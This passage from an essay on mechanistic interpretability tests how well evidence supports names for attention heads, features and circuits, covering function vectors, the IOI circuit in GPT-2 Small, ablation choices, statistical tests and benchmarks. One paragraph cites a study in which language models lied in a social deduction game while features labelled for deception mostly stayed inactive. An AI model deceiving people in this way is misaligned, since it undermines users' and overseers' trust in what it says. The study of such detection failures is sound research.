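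The repair test casts doubt on calling head 12 in Qwen's layer 23 an arithmetic head. The name seemed to fit because removing the head lowered the log-probability of arithmetic answers three times as much as that of answers in any other family. But restoring it at the answer positions repaired all of the damage, while restoring it at the prompt positions repaired only 2%. The head therefore matters while the model is producing the answer, which is late for choosing an operation. Removing it also made 9% of correct arithmetic answers wrong, but it did the same to as many as 10% of correct answers in the comparison families, mostly because of clock times.

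### What each control rules out

Suppose a patch from the source prompt "8 + 2" into the target prompt "8 − 2" raises the score of "10". The component may perform addition, but the rise could have other causes.

| Control | Source of the activation | Expected result if the head carries the operation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | "5 × 2" | The score of 16 rises, because 8 × 2 = 16 | The head carries the answer "10" |
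| Same computation | "9 − 4" | The answer stays at 6 | The head carries the source's numbers or wording |
| Same prompt | "8 − 2" | Nothing changes | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
| Matched random | A random change of equal size | No consistent move towards 10 | Any change of this size has the same effect |

If patching from "5 × 2" raises the score of "10" as much as patching from "8 + 2" does, the patch has probably moved an answer. If patching from "9 − 4" raises the score of its answer, "5", by a similar amount, the patch has moved something other than an operation, since the source prompt and the patched prompt both ask for subtraction.

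### Clock times in Qwen

Clock-time questions put to Qwen, such as "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?", looked like a promising case. Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest loss in any other family was 0.486 nats, a division by 1.6. Quirke then examined the top-ranked head, which is the first head in the first layer. Restoring it at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with 6% at answer positions. So the model needs this head while it processes the question, which is what we would expect if the head selected the operation.

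Quirke copied this head's activation from addition prompts into subtraction prompts. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which makes that answer 3.4 times as likely. In a control where the source prompts also asked for subtraction, it rose by 1.338 nats, although there was no change of operation to transfer. The first increase is therefore not good evidence that the patch transferred addition. Patching all five heads gave increases of 1.328 nats from addition prompts and 1.600 nats from subtraction prompts. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely, so the patch seems to have moved general context from the source prompt.

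Addition may still have contributed to the 1.209, because the control patch may have moved more context than the addition patch did. An addition prompt can contain the same times as the target, while a subtraction prompt with a different answer can't. But the experiment found no effect beyond what context explains, so it doesn't support the claim that the head carries addition.

The results were similar for the other eight heads and sets of heads in Quirke's main table, which passed the first three tests and failed the fourth. In Mistral, restoring one head at prompt positions repaired all of the damage on questions about dates, but transferring its activation changed the score of the source answer by 0.001 nats and didn't change any answers. Transferring the activations of five heads between Mistral's comparison questions did change the top answer for about 10% of prompts, and accuracy fell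 from 73% to 64.5%. But the same-answer control lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 60%, so changed answers aren't enough to show that the heads do what their name says either.

### Could the test have detected a transfer?

A transfer can fail because the head doesn't carry the operation, or because the procedure can't move an operation that the head does carry. A *positive control* helps distinguish these cases by first applying the procedure where the researcher already knows there is something to find.

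Quirke's first positive control used a function vector, a vector that makes a model perform a particular task. Adding one to Qwen raised its success rate on comparison questions from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unclear. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the success rate was 0.00 with or without the vector. The head transfers also had to override an explicit instruction, so this control worked only in the easier situation.

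For the second control, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract single digits three times, each from a different random starting point (*seed*). All three networks learned the task perfectly, but only one concentrated the choice of operation in an activation that Quirke could move. In that network, the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best random control reached 0.33. The other two networks may have had no such activation, so they don't count as failures of the procedure.

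The procedure can therefore detect some transferable states, but neither control shows that it would detect an operation carried by an attention head in a large model. So Quirke concludes that passing the first three tests doesn't guarantee transfer, but doesn't claim that the models lack a transferable operation.

### What 0 out of 32 can exclude

Quirke also tested Qwen on problems such as (7 − 2) × 3. A direction in the residual stream clearly separated problems with a plus inside the brackets from those with a minus. Quirke added this direction while Qwen wrote its answer, to try to make it use the other operation (which would give 27 instead of 15 in this example). In 32 trials, the answer never matched the other operation, whether Quirke tried to induce addition or subtraction.

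Zero successes don't mean that the true success rate is zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 32 failures in a row is (1 − p)³². The upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

(1 − p)³² = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/32) ≈ 0.109

The result therefore excludes success rates above about 11%. Quirke had decided in advance that a rate of 30% would be a meaningful effect, and at that rate the chance of seeing no successes is about 1 in 90,000. But at a rate of 5%, that chance is 19%, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. To bring the upper bound below 1%, Quirke would have needed 368 trials without a success.

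The bound applies only to this direction, layer, range of strengths and type of prompt. Trials built from one template may not be fully independent. In one of the two directions, the injected vector barely affected the model's output, so the zero there is less informative. Results were the same for problems such as (7 − 2) + 3. An attempt to repeat the experiment on Llama failed before the injection, so it provides no evidence either way.

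The main transfer experiment is less precise. Quirke estimates that roughly 8 of the 15 cells received the full test, and the table of transfer results covers six. The older results don't have confidence intervals, so a reader can't calculate how large an effect most of the failed head transfers rule out. The experiment also tested only attention heads, but an operation could be in the MLPs or spread over many components. The study has a single author, and other researchers would need to repeat it with more questions and wordings.

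### When transfer works

Function vectors come from research on *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it should answer "dirty". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a vector for each task as follows:

1. Run the model on many such prompts and average each attention head's output at the last token.
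2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Insert one head's average output into the shuffled run, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
4. Repeat this for every head over many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect. For GPT-J, they chose 10 of 448.
5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for the task.

They then added the vector to the residual stream of prompts that had shuffled examples or no examples at all. These are the average accuracies for six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and plurals:

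| Model | No examples (%) | With vector (%) | Shuffled examples (%) | With vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The test included only questions the model could answer correctly when given ten proper examples, so the accuracies measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector recovers. The vector also worked in ordinary text. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. This is much better evidence for a name than damage from ablation, because the vector made the model do the named task in prompts that didn't ask for it.

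*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors did not induce tasks without examples in Gemma 3 models. In models where they did, the effective vectors came mostly from the colon tokens before the answers.

The name "antonym vector" is also too broad, according to Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They built function vectors from open-ended English prompts, open-ended French prompts and English multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles across the open-ended and multiple-choice formats. They then gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, followed by the word "salty". The antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts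 favoured the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. A more accurate name for the first vector would be "antonyms in open-ended English prompts".

### Different tests select different heads

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. They compared each head's outputs for every pair among 1,050 prompts, and scored the head by how well the similarity of its outputs matched whether the two prompts shared a concept. In all four models they studied, none of the top five heads by this score were among the top five by causal effect. The two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads.

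*Concept vectors* are the summed outputs of the new heads. For "salty", the concept vectors from all three formats favoured "sweet", by 35 to 54 points. But across tasks they generally had smaller effects than function vectors from matching prompts, and they did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the concept. Either group of heads could plausibly be called "the antonym heads". The function-vector heads can start the task, while the concept-vector heads represent it more consistently but seem only to strengthen it once it is in the prompt.

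How behaviour is measured can also change which heads appear to matter. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads narrowly, as heads that continue repeated sequences, and argues separately that they drive in-context learning in general. This separation let other researchers challenge the second claim without disputing the first.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, taking the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups didn't overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the scores were correlated, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score.

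This correlation had misled researchers in earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they removed random heads. When they repeated this but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with over a billion parameters fell about as much as it did with random removal. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

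The earlier work had also measured how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and called this "in-context learning" too. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the models with over 345 million parameters. A report that names "the in-context learning heads" therefore has to specify which of the two abilities it means.

Different sets of heads can produce vectors that induce the same task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task departs from what the average text would produce. On one task, only 2 of its top 10 heads were also in the top 10 by causal effect. The vector built from its top 10 still transferred the task better than the one built from the causal top 10, scoring 0.40 against 0.27 when both used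 the heads' unadjusted outputs. So successful transfer shows that a set of heads contains enough information to induce the task, but not that they are the only heads the name fits.

### Labels for features

Feature labels usually have weaker support than the names of attention heads. A sparse autoencoder feature's label usually comes from the texts on which the feature is most active, so it is a hypothesis about *when* the feature is active. But people also use labels to decide which features to steer with, and steering depends on what a feature *does* to the output.

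In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both claims on labels GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels from the highest-scoring 0.6%. Even so, the neurons were active on only 64% of the test cases that matched their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the cases on which the neurons were active.

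A wrong label can score well because the scoring used only ten texts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random texts will rarely include "2001", so the error usually goes unnoticed. A good score also means little unless it is higher than the scores of labels for a network with random weights.

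To test what the neurons do, Huang and colleagues took prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a neuron labelled "years" with its value for a different year. If the neuron represents the year, the model's answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had the effects their labels suggest. A single neuron may be too small a part of the representation to change the answer alone, but then the label should describe the larger group of neurons.

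*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) turns this distinction into two tests for features. In the *input test*, a language model writes some sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and others that shouldn't. In the *output test*, the researchers amplify the feature and two random ones, and a language model picks which of the three sets of generated texts fits the label. Labels based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, while labels based on the words that the feature makes more likely did better on the output test.

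One feature in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study was active on text about business competition, but amplifying it produced text about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war", which neither would suggest alone. For 100 features, the researchers compared a label based on the text that activated the feature with a label based on the text that amplifying it produced. The labels were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For the other 46, one label was more general than the other, or the two described complementary aspects. The researchers included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

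*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that features whose activity closely matches their associated words are relatively poor for steering, even when they look relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour isn't the best way to produce it.

A steering sweep can show that a feature's label is misleading. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on sentences like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers steered the feature at five strengths while asking the model eight questions about its identity. Disclaimers became rarer at both extremes, whereas if the feature caused them, suppressing it should have reduced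 them and amplifying it should not. The test covered one feature in a small model, and extreme strengths can disrupt a model generally, but the result is enough to reject the simple reading of the label, that the feature causes disclaimers.

Some labels are unreliable even for detection. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined features with automatic labels such as "deception and manipulation" while models lied in a social deduction game. Most stayed inactive, and only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. The labels may have been accurate for the texts they were based on, which could have been news stories or novels about deception. Writing about deception is different from lying, and a model can lie without using any of the words that such texts have in common.

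## Does the circuit explain the whole behaviour?

A circuit report names many components and claims that together they produce a behaviour. The most studied example is GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing the sentences about Mary and John, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

In *indirect object identification* (IOI), a model reads an unfinished sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to" and has to supply the person who receives the milk, "Mary", who is the sentence's indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

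Their explanation is that the model finds the names, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assign the work to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

| Heads | Number | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", where the name occurred before |
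| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Move the signal to the end of the prompt, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Replace the name movers if a researcher removes them |

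This account combines four claims: the 26 heads are enough to do the task, no other head is needed to explain it, none of the 26 is superfluous, and each has the role in the table.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined a score for each of the first three claims. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference. To compute F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. C \ K is the circuit without the heads in K.

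- A circuit is *faithful* if |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- It is *complete* if |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- It is *minimal* if, for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads in it for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A hypothetical model shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Head A adds 3 to the logit difference and head R adds 0.5. Head B is a backup that adds 2.5 when A is missing and nothing otherwise. A researcher proposes the circuit {A, R}.

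| What is running | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Full model | 3.5 |
| Circuit {A, R} | 3.5 |
| Full model without A | 3.0 |
| Circuit without A | 0.5 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, but when A is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit falls 2.5 points short because the researcher missed B. The example also shows why the definition of minimality allows for removing other heads first. In the corrected circuit {A, B, R}, B looks superfluous because removing it alone changes nothing. But if A is removed first, removing B lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5.

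The real circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. The evidence for completeness was mixed. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a search algorithm built to maximise the gap between the circuit and the model. The gap was small for the random sets and the classes, but the search found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Wang and colleagues could not explain what the circuit was missing, as these sets mixed heads from several classes.

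*Interpretability in the Wild* also compares the circuit with a naive version that leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. The naive circuit has only 13 heads, but its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the naive circuit showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the model's performance fell much less. But the search algorithm found sets of heads whose removal left similarly large gaps between the model and each of the two circuits.

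Every head passed the minimality test, with effects from 1% to 37% of the model's logit difference. But the test ignores the direction of the effect. Removing the last of the three name movers, after the other two had been removed, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although that head's role is to promote the right name. So a large minimality score shows that a head affects the logit difference in some setting, but not that it helps.

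The evidence that 26 heads are enough is also limited to the case where all the MLPs are running and the other heads supply their average output. When Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means that the model preferred the wrong name.

### The ablation is part of the claim

The figure of 87% depends on how the researchers disabled the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six choices that anyone who tests a circuit has to make:

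- the size of the parts, such as whole heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate a component's whole output, one connection (*edge*) to a later component, or a whole path from input to output
- the replacement, such as zero, an average or the activation from another prompt
- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain positions
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
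- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Depending on three choices about how to ablate, the IOI circuit's score ranged from below 0%, where the circuit prefers the wrong name, to above 100%, where it prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. Ablating edges instead of whole outputs gave much higher scores, while ablating at every position instead of particular ones gave lower scores. Replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of an average also lowered scores, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and particular positions, so the test that best matches their hypothesis ablates edges at those positions. The circuit's median score on that test was well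 over 100%.

The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 for the model, and 3 and 1.5 for the circuit. If we average first, both have a mean of 2.25, and the circuit scores 100%. If we compute a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 300%, which average to 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave their circuit a lower score than averaging the percentages would have. Miller and colleagues found that the score also rose steadily as they used more sentences to compute the replacement averages.

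Miller and colleagues argue that none of these methods has to be the single right one. Their example is a tiny transformer whose true algorithm is known because a program called Tracr compiled it into the weights. At each position, the transformer computes the share of the characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads reads only each token's position from the input. Replacing this signal with zeros destroys the position information, so the edge that carries it seems essential. But replacing it with the signal from another input changes nothing, because position 3 has the same signal in every input, so the edge seems superfluous. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

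An earlier comparison of three automatic circuit-finding methods was distorted because it mixed two kinds of ablation. The methods searched by swapping in activations from other inputs, but they were scored against a circuit defined by zero ablation, so they appeared to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuit by swapping activations too, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

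If an ablation sets the outputs of heads outside the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit to zero, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. If it instead replaces those outputs with averages over sentences that contain other names, the heads outside the circuit still supply the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to choose between the two names. A description of the circuit is therefore incomplete unless it states which ablation was used.

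Other circuits also have faithfulness scores far from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. One of its circuits scored 3.48 and another 0.07. Including more features brought the scores closer to 1, though not steadily.

### Other prompts

An average can also hide prompts that the circuit doesn't explain, because a circuit can overshoot the model's logit difference on some prompts and undershoot it on others. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit was consistently more faithful when the prompt began "When John and Mary" than when it began "When Mary and John", with John as the giver in both. Faithfulness also varied widely between individual prompts. A few scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close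 to zero.

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to design prompts that should cause errors. If the model discards names that appear twice, repeating the right name should make it fail, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. This raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

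This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates. It is also evidence that the three-step explanation is incomplete. Under that explanation, the model has no name left to output when both names appear twice, but it still preferred the right name on about 77% of these prompts. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis doesn't cover.

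The description of the behaviour depends on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured GPT-2 Small's accuracy at 79.7% on prompts with varied names, places, objects and templates, far below the 99.3% obtained by comparing only the two names. That comparison counts a prompt as correct even if the model's most likely next word is "the" or "her". In the original study, the right name had an average probability of 49%. The circuit is an account of how the model chooses between two names, and it wasn't tested as an account of everything the model might write next.

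### Statistical tests

It is hard to judge whether 87% is a good score without knowing how other circuits would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the model as to do worse. They allowed anything from 40 to 60%.
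- *Independence*: after removing the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance on the same prompts.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to six circuits:

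| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences, in a two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI, in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Python result is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix lists it among the failures and reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges matter more than random ones.

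The IOI circuit did better than the model on 24% of prompts. This is closer to half than for any of the other circuits found in trained models, which did so on 3 to 10%. A circuit that is slightly but consistently worse than the model will fail this test even if its average score is high. The IOI circuit's failure on minimality doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result either, because they tested heads and could choose which other heads to remove first, while Shi and colleagues tested single edges in the intact circuit. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness.

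A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant discrepancy, so passing is less informative than it sounds. A test is more likely to miss a discrepancy on a small dataset, and the circuit for repeated sequences passed the independence test on only 40 texts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real discrepancy.

The circuits did better on easier tests that compare them with random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, even though they fail the strict tests.

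Judging a circuit by the damage its removal does can be misleading. For both GPT-2 circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement activations came from similar sentences, but not with zero ablation.

### A shared benchmark

If every group picks its own ablation and metric, readers can't compare their scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the tasks, the alternative prompts and the metrics. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, and the models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Researchers submit circuits, and the benchmark tests them on private prompts. For IOI, these prompts contain new names and objects.

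Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A method usually ranks edges by importance, so it can produce a circuit of any size. They therefore measure f for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

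CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the average faithfulness, f, across circuit sizes from 0 to 1, where size is the share of the model's edges in the circuit. Higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the average distance between f and 1, which is a perfect match, so 0 is best. If f is 1.5 for half of the sizes and 0.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5. CPR suits a researcher who wants to find the components that help the model do well, but one who wants to explain what the model does, including its mistakes, needs CMD.

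For IOI in GPT-2 Small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. The best method, *edge activation patching*, measures the effect of each edge separately and reached 0.02. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, the best CMD was 0.18, so success on IOI is a poor predictor of how well a method will do elsewhere. The best method overall was a faster approximation that estimates each edge's effect from gradients.

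Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do IOI with a circuit they had chosen in advance, so they knew which edges belonged to it. Edge activation patching ranked the model's edges with an AUROC of 0.28, worse than guessing, while the best method reached 0.81. They suggest that edge patching may have done badly because it was too slow to run on many examples, and because the effects of single edges don't always predict the effect of removing several together. A method that finds very faithful circuits in one model can therefore be bad at identifying the true circuit in another.

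The benchmark has since become a competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from three teams on circuits. A method that averages the rankings of several others raised the highest CPR for IOI in GPT-2 Small from 2.30 to 2.43. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the model does. The same method had a CMD of 0.03. The two scores must come from different circuits, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 are on average at least 1.43 away from a perfect match. The "best circuit" therefore depends on the metric, even when the model, task and method are fixed.

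### Do the parts do what the explanation says?

None of these scores tests the fourth claim, that each head has its stated role, because a circuit can reproduce the model's output perfectly even if every role listed in the table is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested some roles separately. For all three name movers, the name a head attended to was among the five tokens it promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they swapped in activations that carried the wrong position for the first "John", the wrong name, or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly

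2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the right position and −1 for the wrong one, and t is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the wrong one. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. This is strong evidence that these heads carry both signals, and that position matters more.

Other roles have less support. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads because they lacked time. Only four of the eight backup name movers closely resembled name movers, and they describe the choice of eight as arbitrary.

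*Causal scrubbing* tests the roles and the circuit together. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, and it works like this:

1. Write the explanation as a graph. Each node stands for something the model is supposed to compute, such as "which name appears twice", and corresponds to a part of the model.
2. For each part, find other inputs on which the explanation gives that node the same value, and swap in the activation from one of them. If a part supposedly detects only whether a number is even, its activation for 4 should be interchangeable with its activation for 18.
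3. Replace everything that the explanation calls irrelevant with activations from random inputs.
4. Measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

If the explanation is right, these swaps should do no harm. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

score = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_random is the loss when the outputs are unrelated to the inputs. If L_random is 5, the model's normal loss is 3 and the loss after the swaps is 3.4, the score is (5 − 3.4)/(5 − 3), or 80%. *Causal Scrubbing*, a summary of the method by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes applying it to repeated sequences in a small language model and to a network that checks whether brackets are balanced.

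In its full form, the method treats each path through the network separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the test is often impractical. A high score also doesn't require a detailed explanation. An explanation with one node that covers the whole model scores 100%, because nothing in it is irrelevant, but it explains nothing. The test also gives the same score to any explanations that sort inputs into the same groups. For example, "detects even numbers" and "detects odd numbers" allow exactly the same swaps.

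Errors can also cancel out. An IOI explanation that wrongly listed the negative name movers as irrelevant might make the right name more likely. That would lower the loss and could hide damage from mistakes elsewhere in the explanation.

MIB has a separate track that tests the roles of features, one variable at a time. Suppose a researcher claims that certain features hold the carried digit in addition. For "17 + 25", the carried digit is 1. The benchmark replaces those features with their values from "30 + 47", where nothing is carried. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. With the best method at the best layer, Llama-3.1 gave the predicted answer 65% of the time, and Gemma-2 did so 44% of the time. These experiments used only sums that the models could solve, so inability to add doesn't explain the failures. Either the methods didn't isolate the carried digit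 cleanly, or the models don't add in quite this way. Across the tasks, DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

This kind of test still compares only final answers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024, published at ICML 2025) argues that an explanation should also match the model's internal states. It treats an explanation as a series of steps and sets out axioms that the series should satisfy, each within a stated margin of error. Each step should give the right result when its input is right. The steps up to any point should also give the right result when run in sequence, a separate requirement because errors accumulate. Finally, replacing the early part of the model with the corresponding steps of the explanation should not change the output.

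For IOI, a researcher would have to check whether the model's activations match "John appears twice" after the second step, and whether the later layers still output "Mary" when they receive that result from the explanation instead of the earlier layers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* describes its axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so an explanation that satisfies all of them could still be wrong.

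## Is it the only explanation that fits?

Even if a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour and each of its parts passes its own test, a different circuit may do just as well. Calling an explanation "the circuit" or "the deception feature" implies that it is the only one that fits. The usual scores can't support this claim, because they measure how well one explanation fits, not how many others would fit too.

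### Identification

In causal inference, evidence *identifies* an explanation if it rules out all the others. Otherwise, it leaves a set of explanations that it can't distinguish, which Joshi and colleagues call an *equivalence class*. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't show which one it is, but a magnet will. Distinguishing rival explanations of a neural network similarly takes a prompt or an intervention for which they predict different outputs. Without such a test, more data of the same kind supports all of them equally.

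Most experiments also rely on *identification assumptions*, conditions that must hold for the result to single out the claimed cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists such assumptions for four methods. One method, causal abstraction, matches parts of a network to the steps of a simpler algorithm. The last column of the table adds one possible test for each assumption.

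| Method | Assumption | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components account for all causal pathways | Remove the same components from the circuit and the full model, and compare |
| | The patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway | Patch the whole activation too, and check that the effect has the same direction |
| | The metric captures the behaviour of interest | Repeat with a second metric, such as the separate logits |
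| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own, not one of many possible sets | Train autoencoders of other sizes and compare |
| | Features don't break down into simpler ones | Try to rebuild each feature from those of a smaller autoencoder |
| | Each feature stands for one concept | Read a random sample of the texts that activate it, not only the top ones |
| | No causally relevant feature is missing | Run the model on the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure what it loses |
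| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm survives interventions | Intervene on inputs that the search didn't use |
| | The search finds real matches, not statistical artefacts | Run the same search on a network with random weights |
| Probing with ablation | The concept is in a few neurons or a small subspace | Ablate larger and larger sets, and see when the behaviour changes |
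| | The ablation removes the concept completely | Train a new, more flexible probe afterwards |
| | The change in behaviour reflects the concept | Measure behaviours that shouldn't depend on it |

A good score doesn't show that these assumptions hold. If a patch closes half of the gap between two runs, its effect is 0.5 whether it worked through the model's usual pathway or a dormant one. But not every claim depends on every assumption. "Patching this head changed 40% of answers" depends on almost none, while "this is the circuit that chooses the answer" depends on all three assumptions for patching.

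### Two accounts of one network

A dispute about small networks shows how two explanations can fit much of the same evidence. The networks learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects, such as five cards. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of rule a *group*. Each network receives two permutations and is trained to output the permutation that results from combining them. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds two numbers, one determined by each input permutation, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A final layer turns these outputs into a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

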